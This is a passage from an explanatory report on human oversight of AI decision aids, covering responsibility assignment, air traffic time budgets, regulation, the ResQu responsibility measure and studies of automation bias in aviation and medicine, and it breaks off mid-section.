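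Little research exists on separating responsibility from authority, but its findings are consistent. Much of it comes from nuclear plants and from expert systems of the 1980s. These were programs that diagnosed faults by asking a technician questions, while the technician remained responsible for the result. This worked badly when a case had complications. Today's systems are far more capable and will fail on fewer cases, but when they do fail, the person working with them is in much the same position as the technician. In 1991, the aviation researcher Charles Billings argued that people must keep effective authority if they are to remain responsible for safe operation. A "reject" button gives the controller formal authority, but whether that authority is effective depends on what else the controller has.

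### A test for every assignment

The National Academies committee reports that a NATO working group (Boardman and Butcher, 2019) concluded that people have meaningful control over an AI system only if they have freedom of choice, can affect what the system does, have time to engage with it and change its behaviour, understand the situation well enough, and can predict what the system and its surroundings will do.

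All five conditions concern the operator and the machine. They omit the employer, who decides how many operators are on shift and what happens to one who says no. If the employer's role is added, an organisation can use the conditions to check each duty it assigns, by asking whether the named person has the information, authority, time, skill and organisational backing to carry it out.

For example, a controller who must check every proposal has the information to do so if the display shows the heights and speeds that the adviser assumed, and the authority if they can reject a proposal without anyone's permission. They have the skill if they have recently practised rejecting bad proposals, not just passed a course on the software. Organisational backing covers the roster, the hours set aside for practice, and a manager who supports the controller when a reasonable rejection delays a flight.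 Whether the controller has enough time requires a calculation, which is given below.

A duty has to pass on all five counts, because a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. More training does not give a controller more time to act, for example, and ample staffing does not reveal an assumption that the display hides. If a duty fails, the organisation can supply what is missing, move the duty to somebody who has it, or drop the duty and have a senior manager sign for the remaining risk. Managers will dislike the last option, but it is safer than keeping a duty that nobody can carry out, because other people rely on it being done.

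Regulators may also rely on human checking. In a paper presented to aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA suggested that an AI tool may not need qualification, the formal evidence that it works, if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. EASA was writing about tools that approved organisations use, such as those for analysing data, and not about an adviser in live traffic. Still, a developer will be tempted to argue that the adviser also needs less evidence because the controller checks everything. If the controller cannot do that checking, accepting the argument would weaken the evidence requirement with no effective check to compensate. EASA warns in the same paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

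Organisations can promise support for responsible AI and then fail to provide it. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI, and a small office helps teach staff about them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that an October 2026 audit found the office had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the officials asked for more access to expertise, which the office was supposed to provide.

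### The time budget

The earlier budget for the air traffic example gave the controller 60 seconds per conflict, plus 30 seconds for the aircraft to turn. Suppose the employer then times controllers in a simulator and finds that a proper check takes longer. (These figures are also invented.) Noticing the alert takes 10 seconds, checking the advice 45, deciding 15, and instructing the pilot 20:

10 + 45 + 15 + 20 = 90 seconds

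That fits within the 120 seconds of warning, but the aircraft needs the remaining 30 seconds to turn. The controller can therefore only just fulfill the duty to check one proposal, with no margin.

A controller who handles two simultaneous conflicts in turn needs 180 seconds, so the second instruction would go out a minute after the second pair of aircraft had lost separation. To keep both pairs separated, the controller has to finish both radio calls within the first 90 seconds. Noticing the two alerts together takes 10 seconds and the calls take 40, which leaves 40 seconds for checking and deciding, or 20 seconds per proposal instead of 60. The written procedure still requires the controller to check both proposals, but 20 seconds is too short to check either one properly.

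A second alert that comes less than 90 seconds after the first causes the same trouble as two arriving together, because the controller is still busy. If alerts arrive at random, six an hour on average, the chance that another follows within 90 seconds is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%, so this happens nearly once an hour. At two alerts an hour, the chance falls to about 5%, or once in ten hours. Real conflicts probably bunch together more than this, since storms and busy periods cause several at a time.

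Average workload would hide this as well, since six alerts an hour at 90 seconds each come to only nine minutes of work.

The drilled response suggested earlier as a fallback saves time. Using it for one pair and fully checking the proposal for the other takes 10 + 20 + 45 + 15 + 20 = 110 seconds, which is still 20 seconds too long. Using it for both takes 50 seconds. So the employer could rewrite the duty to say that the controller checks the proposal when one alert is open and uses the drilled response for both pairs when two are. This may impress a regulator less than "the controller checks every proposal", but controllers can do it. The employer could also make the supervisor responsible for splitting the airspace between two controllers before the alerts become too frequent, which would require a forecast of alerts and a second controller in the building.

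### A responsibility table for the adviser

Once the duties are limited to what people can do, the employer can list them in a table. This table leaves out liability, which depends on national law and the contracts between the parties.

| Party | Task | Authority | Responsible for | Accountable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds, tests and updates the adviser | Releases or withdraws a version | Keeping errors within the stated 2% and showing what each proposal assumes | Design faults and limits it knew about but did not disclose |
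| Employer | Sets staffing, training and procedures | Puts the adviser into service or takes it out | Making sure that every duty passes the test | Rosters, training and the decision to use the adviser |
| Supervisor | Watches the load on each controller | Splits the airspace, limits traffic or switches the adviser off | Keeping alerts infrequent enough to check | Decisions about load on that shift |
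| Controller | Checks proposals and instructs pilots | Accepts, changes or rejects any proposal | Checking one open proposal, or giving the drilled response to two | Instructions sent, given what the controller could have known |
| AI system | Predicts conflicts and proposes solutions | None | None | None |

The AI system does much of the work but has no duties. It cannot account for its actions to an inquiry as a person must, and a penalty would have no effect on it. The responsibility table must therefore list any failure in the system's task under another party. The developer is responsible for a wrong proposal if the software was faulty, and the employer is responsible if it used the system in conditions for which nobody had tested it.

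The other rows have to pass the same test as the controller's, though they are easy to overlook because the controller is the most visible person in the system. The developer can keep errors within 2% only if the employer reports the proposals that controllers rejected. The supervisor's power to limit traffic has little effect if a neighbouring centre can refuse to hold aircraft back.

The table is harder to fill in when the AI system acts for itself, as it does at EASA's Level 2 and above. The AI system's row then includes some authority but still no responsibility. In its 2024 guidance, EASA listed managing shared operational authority among the main challenges. For advanced automation, EASA's 2026 paper suggests that regulators ask applicants who remains responsible for the decision, but it does not answer the question.

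### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have proposed a more demanding standard, "meaningful human control." The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted to rule out a person who merely presses a button when a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that pressing the button doesn't guarantee real control, and that people can control a system without touching it. In their account, meaningful human control requires the system to meet two conditions.

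The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Suppose one of two converging aircraft is carrying a passenger who has had a heart attack. Everyone involved would want the other aircraft to take the detour. If the adviser always proposes turning whichever aircraft would use less fuel on the detour, and has no way of taking the emergency into account, it fails to track their reasons, even if a hurried controller approves every proposal.

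The tracing condition is met when an outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition can fail even when everybody is competent, because the necessary knowledge may be split between people. For example, the developer may know exactly where the model is weak but not that controllers use it in storms, while the controllers don't know about the weakness.

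Neither condition is easy to verify. Tracking depends on whose reasons count, and the airline, the controller and the people living under the flight path want different things. A system can also give the right answers in every test for the wrong reasons, then fail in a situation that nobody tested. For tracing, an exam can show that an engineer has read the list of known limits, but it can hardly show that the engineer understands how the system will affect a control room under difficult conditions, or determine how much understanding is enough.

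Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) later tried to bring the idea closer to engineering by deriving four design properties from the two conditions. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which would rule out the double bind. This property is easier to check than "responds to moral reasons", though somebody still has to judge what counts as a match.

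The NATO group's conditions are better for approving a system, because a team with a simulator and a stopwatch can check several of them. Tracking and tracing are more useful earlier. Asking which reasons the adviser should respond to is a good way to find test scenarios, such as the medical emergency. Asking who understands both the model and the control room may reveal that nobody does, while there is still time for the developer's engineers to spend a week sitting with controllers.

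### How current rules divide the duties

Three sets of rules differ considerably in how much authority and responsibility they leave with the person at the controls. None was written for air traffic controllers.

| Rule | Who gets the main duties | What stays with the person at the controls | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The developer and the organisation using the system | Overseeing the system, with the power to disregard or stop it | Law since 2024, but these duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
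| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials, commanders and operators | Using the weapon with care and within the law | January 2023 text, which the president ordered the Pentagon to update by early September 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company that gets the vehicle authorised | Taking over on request, insurance and roadworthiness | Passed in May 2024; government target for full implementation is the second half of 2027 |

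The EU AI Act splits the duties for high-risk systems between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the organisation using the system, the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also requires the deployer to monitor the system and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous.

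The two articles cover most of the assignment test: information in Article 14, and authority, skill and support in Article 26. Neither explicitly requires that the overseer have enough time. A regulator could reasonably read that requirement into the word "effectively", but an employer could train and empower its controllers, meet every explicit requirement, and still give them 180 seconds of work to do in 120 seconds.

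These duties were to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (2026).

The Act would probably apply to the air traffic adviser only indirectly. It leaves most of aviation to EASA, whose rules have to take account of only Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section contains Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Act's design requirements for the adviser would apply through EASA's rules, while the employer's duties would have to come from aviation law.

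The Act does not cover systems that are only for military use. In the United States, the main policy on those systems is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that the directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but that manual control, or even a human in the loop, is not required. Once deployed, the weapon can operate by itself.

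Most of the human's responsibility therefore comes before the weapon does anything. To meet it, a commander must predict fairly well what the weapon will do after it is activated, which takes more information and skill than an operator would need to approve each shot. The directive provides some help. According to US senator Ruben Gallego (2026), its procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow people to terminate their operation. The National Academies committee adds that trained operators must find the interface easy to understand. The directive also gives senior officials duties at each stage from development to use, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has revealed little about how it applies them.

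All this describes the January 2023 version. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it had never been on a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline for the update was 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text. Gallego worried that a quick revision would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

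Other documents take different approaches. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be true of current practice, but the directive does not require it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the department to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This wording is better than only naming somebody to blame, which could create a double bind, because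 it makes the department responsible for enabling people to exercise that responsibility.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the human operator. A company that wants its car to count as self-driving must get it authorised and answer for the way it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding that arise from how it drives. Cars that need nobody in that seat must have a licensed operator instead. Under a 2018 law, if the car injures somebody while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

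This avoids the double bind for most of the journey, because the person is not responsible for the driving while the car is doing it. The difficulty arises mainly when the car asks the person to take over. Once the time allowed for this ends, the user-in-charge is responsible again, even if they were answering emails a minute before. The Act deals with this more directly than the European or American rules do. The authorisation requirements must give the person enough time to get ready, and the car must cope safely if the person does not respond.

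The detailed rules will set how many seconds count as enough. In 2025 the government announced plans to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. Until a car is authorised, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver, no matter how much of the steering the software does.

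## How to measure the operator's share in the outcome

Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that the operator's own choices determine, given what the AI system did. An employer can make an air traffic controller responsible for checking every proposal from an AI adviser, but if the controller passes them all on unchanged, the aircraft fly where the adviser would have sent them anyway. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a way to calculate causal responsibility. Its main example is an autonomous weapon, because governments had promised to keep a human in the loop but had no way to measure what that human would contribute.

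### The formula

The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For anything with two possible results, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Let Z be the action that the operator and AI finally carry out, and let A be everything on the AI's side: the data it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the final action. H(Z|A) is the uncertainty left for somebody who has already seen everything in A. The operator's causal responsibility is the second as a share of the first:

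Resp(Z) = H(Z|A) / H(Z)

In the model, only the AI and the operator affect the final action, so whatever the AI's side leaves unexplained must come from the operator.

Suppose an AI advises "act" in half of cases, and the operator overrides that advice as often as the opposite advice. The final action is also "act" half the time, so H(Z) is one bit. If the operator overrides the AI in 20% of cases, someone who has seen the advice can predict the action correctly 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or 0.72 bits, and the operator's score is 0.72. The score falls to 0.29 if the operator overrides the AI in 5% of cases, and to 0.08 if the operator does so in 1%.

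Entropy rises steeply at first, so the first few departures add the most to the score. A score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that the operator decided 72% of the cases.

The score is 0 when the AI's side completely determines the final action, and 1 when the final action is independent of it. In the example, an operator scores 1 by departing from the AI's advice in exactly half of cases, because knowing the advice then doesn't help predict the action. Departing more often lowers the score, and an operator who always does the opposite of the advice scores 0, because anyone who knows the advice can predict the action perfectly.

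For a system that only gives advice, the operator's share is calculated from records as [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X), where X is the operator's choice, Y is the advice and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. Some later papers misprint the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which gives a wrong answer unless the advice and the choices have the same entropy.

### What the model predicts

To predict a score before a system is in use, Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who knows how good the AI is and has some independent information. They measure each party's ability by its sensitivity, which is how well it can tell a real target from something that resembles one.

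The operator's share falls as the AI gets better and rises as the operator gets better. When the AI's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the share drops below 20%, and when it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the share is about 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor AI gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

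The operator should also rely less on an AI whose designers weighed the possible errors differently than the operator does. In one comparison, where the AI had three times the operator's sensitivity, the operator's share was under 10% when their thresholds for acting were similar, but 40–50% when the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. A controller might therefore reasonably discount a very accurate conflict detector if its designers had set it to give an alert on very weak evidence.

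If time is ignored, the model gives the same score to a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, and one "on the loop", who can only veto it. This is a major omission when the time limit is 120 seconds, because if the human responds too slowly, the action goes ahead under a veto system but not under an approval system.

### What people did in experiments

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on students who played factory inspectors. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it was an intact or defective item. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Students did 100 trials with each of two systems, and the researchers analyzed only the last 50.

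In the first experiment, the researchers gave 60 students a task and made it harder for half of them by making the heights overlap more. One system was right about 69% of the time and the other about 87%. The second experiment gave 30 students the harder task and two systems with equally high sensitivity but very different thresholds for calling an item defective. In a third experiment, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 pairs of students did the harder task, with one student deciding and the other watching.

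| Experiment | Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| First | Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| First | High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| First | High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Low | Accurate, same threshold | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Low | Accurate, different threshold | 73% | 85% |
| Third (pairs) | Low | Less accurate | 69% | 81% |
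| Third (pairs) | Low | Accurate | 12% | 49% |

Across the six conditions of the first two experiments, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. The model ranks the conditions almost perfectly, but its predictions can be much too low. Where it predicted a share of 12%, students took 43–49% in all three experiments.

That gap came from poor performers who overrated themselves, and it made their results worse. In the third experiment, the response rates imply that participants using the accurate system classified about 81% of items correctly, whereas copying its light every time would have given 87%. The 49% therefore reflects human involvement that lowered accuracy, though a manager could mistake it for a sign of healthy involvement.

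These participants were mostly engineering students doing an abstract task, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Controllers seldom get such clear feedback. How people understand their role may matter too. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) found, in a similar task with 400 participants, that people contributed less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it advised them. An employer who moves a controller from approving proposals to vetoing them should therefore expect the controller's share to fall, even if the software does not improve.

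### How people judge the operator's share

The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, those with the hard task gave themselves 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.3 with the less accurate one. Those with the easier task gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. Average ratings followed the measured shares closely, but a statistical analysis suggested that the students' opinion of the system influenced their ratings more than their actual contribution did.

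Douer and Meyer concluded that students judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. They based this on rescaled scores, and rescaling can hide a difference in level. The raw scores for another person were higher, but they came from a single question with different wording, so they do not prove a bias either.

The pairs gave a better comparison, because both students answered the same questions about the same performance. The students who made the decisions rated their share at 4.5 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the accurate one. The observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. Observers did not assign the deciding students significantly more responsibility overall, but they adjusted their ratings less for the system's accuracy. This is a problem for an operator who sensibly follows a very accurate system while a manager observes.

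Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a starker disagreement at a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and indicates that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. An operator who suspects a false alert can climb a ladder to check, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs about 5,040 shekels. But 99.975% of alerts are right, while operators' own judgment of whether a tank is empty is right only about 90% of the time. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert, even a suspicious one, and an operator who does so has a causal responsibility of zero.

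The researchers then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all assigned that operator full or nearly full responsibility.

Douer and colleagues call these five opinions anecdotal and compare them to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their situation. The managers had a better case than this implies. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. Using the paper's own costs, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, and someone who knew when the tank was filled could easily have estimated a higher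 chance than that. The operator didn't know, but could have called the supervisor. The model doesn't include the option of asking a colleague, so its value of zero applies to a general policy of obeying alerts and doesn't establish whether obeying this one was sensible.

The managers may also have been judging something other than causal share. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* points out that judgements of responsibility can also reflect an actor's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent the error.

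### Testing the measure

The air traffic adviser shows how little the score reveals about the quality of an operator's decisions. Suppose it proposes left and right turns equally often, and whenever its proposal is wrong, the other turn is right. Three controllers work with it:

| Controller | Departs from the adviser | Score | Wrong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every wrong proposal | 2% of cases | 0.14 | 0% |
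| Overrides at random | 2% of cases | 0.14 | 3.9% |
| Accepts everything | Never | 0 | 2% |

The best and worst controllers get the same score, and the worst could raise theirs by overriding at random more often. If the developer cut the adviser's errors to one in a thousand, the best controller's score would fall to 0.01, even if the controller checked every proposal as carefully as before. Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes, so preventing a collision adds no more to the score than saving a little fuel.

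Another problem is that A includes the AI's data as well as its advice. Suppose the AI receives storm positions but uses them poorly, and the controller rejects every turn it recommends towards a storm. Those rejections keep aircraft out of storms, but they add nothing to the score because somebody with the AI's data could predict them. This cannot happen in Douer and Meyer's weapon example, because they assume that the operator and the machine observe different things. In a control room where both use the same radar, the analyst has to decide how much of the AI's data to include in A, and that choice changes the result.

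Douer and Meyer define their responsibility measure as the operator's average unique contribution to the outcome, and say they are neither recommending nor criticising any way of involving people. On their reading, a careful operator who agrees because the AI is right should score low, since the outcome would have been the same without that operator. This is reasonable for a measure of influence. But "responsibility" is an unfortunate name for it, because a controller who checks a thousand proposals and correctly accepts them all has done everything the job requires.

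Their main conclusion is that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile, because a person with the formal authority to overrule a system may have almost no effect on what it does. Designers can find this out before they build anything. If the operator's only information is the AI's output, a rational operator will do whatever the AI indicates and score zero. Such a duty would also fail the assignment test, because the operator lacks the information to carry it out.

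For a system already in service, the score is most useful alongside the AI's known error rate. If the adviser is wrong in 2% of cases, a controller who catches every error rejects at least 2% of its proposals, and a 2% rejection rate gives a score of 0.14. If the score over several thousand proposals is well below that, wrong proposals must be getting through, and the employer can no longer claim that the controller is an effective safeguard. A score of 0.14 or more does not show that the checking works, because random overrides could produce it. To judge whether it works, the employer needs to know which proposals the controller rejected, and measures of appropriate reliance use that information.

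The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so learning, fatigue or a software update can make an average meaningless. An employer could at least calculate separate scores for periods with one open alert and periods with two, because the controller has far less time to check each proposal when two are open.

### Single events and newer measures

The original ratio is based on entropy, which has to be calculated over many cases, so it cannot measure the operator's share in one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for a single past decision by the operator.

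For the first measure, investigators work out what a rational operator would have believed from their own observations alone, from the system's information alone, and from both together. The score is 0 if the combined belief matches the one based on the system's information, 1 if it matches the one based on the operator's observations, and 0.5 if both sources led to the same belief. The second measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the operator knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and worse actions score lower the more expected benefit they gave up.

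This is closer to what an inquiry needs to establish, because it can clear an operator who made a sensible choice and had bad luck. But the second formula is exponential, so its result depends heavily on the units. An action that is one unit worse than the best scores 0.37. If investigators measure the same loss in units a tenth of the size, the action is ten units worse and scores almost zero. They would have to justify their choice of scale, probably to a lawyer who proposes a different one.

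Other researchers have covered situations that the original model leaves out. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer) presents a version for decisions in which conditions change over time. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert, Abbink and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure for agents moving in a shared space, based on how far one agent's movement reduces the actions open to another. A car that pulls out and leaves a cyclist no choice but to brake would score highly. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) applies this measure to groups, which is useful when two cars together trap a cyclist whom neither would have trapped alone.

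With language models, the operator often supplies the request and the AI produces the result. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) therefore starts from the human's input and measures how much less surprising the output becomes once that input is known, as a share of its original surprise. If a report carries 200 bits of surprise without the user's notes and 150 with them, the user contributed 50 of the 200 bits, or 25%. Unlike the original ratio, this measure works for a single output, but neither accounts for quality. A controller who typed a wrong altitude into a conversational adviser could get a high score for contributing the error.

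## What studies show about operators' over-reliance on AI

Researchers study over-reliance by looking at what people do when the AI's advice is wrong, because causal responsibility does not measure it. Good systems seldom err, so most experiments use seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that researchers insert on purpose.

### How over-reliance arises

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, offers the most influential explanation of over-reliance. Earlier research had mostly treated complacency as a problem of monitoring machines and automation bias as a problem of taking their advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because both depend on how people distribute their attention. Busy operators see the task a reliable machine is already doing as the safest one to neglect. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence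 Shadow*, describes their account as one of attention rather than mere carelessness.

An AI adviser's past reliability strengthens the habit of skipping checks. Each time the adviser is right, a controller who skipped the check has saved time and lost nothing. Suppose a controller checks only every second proposal, and a check always catches an error. If 2% of proposals are wrong, the controller still has about a 60% chance of handling fifty proposals without letting a wrong one pass. Parasuraman and Manzey compared this process to "learned carelessness". Noticing an error reduces operators' trust and prompts them to check more, but a reliable system makes few errors for them to notice.

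Some people look at the contradicting evidence and still follow the advice. Attention may explain part of this, since a person can look at a display without taking it in. People also avoid effort, and accepting the adviser's turn takes a moment, while checking it properly takes 45 seconds in the invented time budget. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that users defer more as an AI's output gets harder to verify independently.

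Another cause of over-reliance is the belief that AI is more knowledgeable than its user. *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence, even when the treatment they were judging had no effect. Doctors also defer to human experts, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice but were led to believe it came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

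Clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The air traffic adviser also presents its suggestion first. It alerts the controller and proposes a turn at the same time, so the controller rarely has an independent solution to compare with the proposal.

### The founding experiments

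Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first clear demonstration of complacency in 1993. Across two experiments, 40 volunteers worked on a simple flight simulation. In the main experiment, they kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the volunteers had to catch those that the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share for some volunteers, either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between the two levels for others.

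Volunteers whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for those whose automation had constant reliability. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected malfunctions very well with either kind of automation, so they were able to do the monitoring but stopped doing enough of it when two other tasks competed for their attention.

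Even the better version of that routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. At six alerts an hour, the air traffic adviser would make one wrong proposal about every eight hours, so a controller would have far less reason to stay alert than the volunteers had.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured omission errors (missing events that an automated aid fails to flag) and commission errors (following an aid's wrong recommendations). They gave 80 students a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid failed to prompt them, on six occasions, students responded correctly to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time,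 even though they had learned that the gauges were always right.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, because students in a laboratory have little training and little at stake. In the study, published in 1998, the pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that came without an alert, such as an altitude change that had not loaded correctly. The researchers then gave them a false engine-fire warning while the other engine indicators stayed normal. All the pilots who received it shut the engine down, although pilots in the study said such a message would not be enough by itself to establish a fire. About two thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

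Such false memories make operators' own accounts of how carefully they checked unreliable. Flying experience did not protect the pilots, but those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The study was small, and each pilot met only a few failures. Shutting down an engine is also a cautious response if a pilot thinks there may be a fire, so the result is weaker evidence about advice that is equally dangerous to accept or reject.

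### When AI gives medical experts wrong advice

Most of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

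*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms that pointed to harmless features. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly, with figures from Sánchez. It also gives the share of falsely marked brain scans that readers rated unremarkable.

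| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the most experienced readers, who resisted the false alarms on brain scans completely, still did badly when the suggested mammogram rating was wrong. The difference may be partly chance, since each brain-scan figure comes from only 30 ratings. It may also reflect how easy the advice was to check. An expert can inspect a marked spot on an artery and dismiss it, while a suggested rating sums up the whole image and gives the reader no specific spot to check.

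The mammography experiment had no unaided readings, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from losing useful help rather than from following bad advice. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because inexperienced radiologists misread four in five mammograms when the AI was wrong, and they are unlikely to do that badly alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy, and accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice.

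Sánchez warns against applying the mammography figures to routine screening, because the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The lack of consequences may have made readers more willing to accept the AI's suggestions, but its frequent errors should have made them more suspicious than a radiologist whose AI has made no errors in the past month.

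AI can also lead experts to make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The drop is large, although the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

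#### Tumour estimates

People often shift their judgement part of the way towards advice, so advice can cause an error even when they do not fully accept it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with a real AI's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

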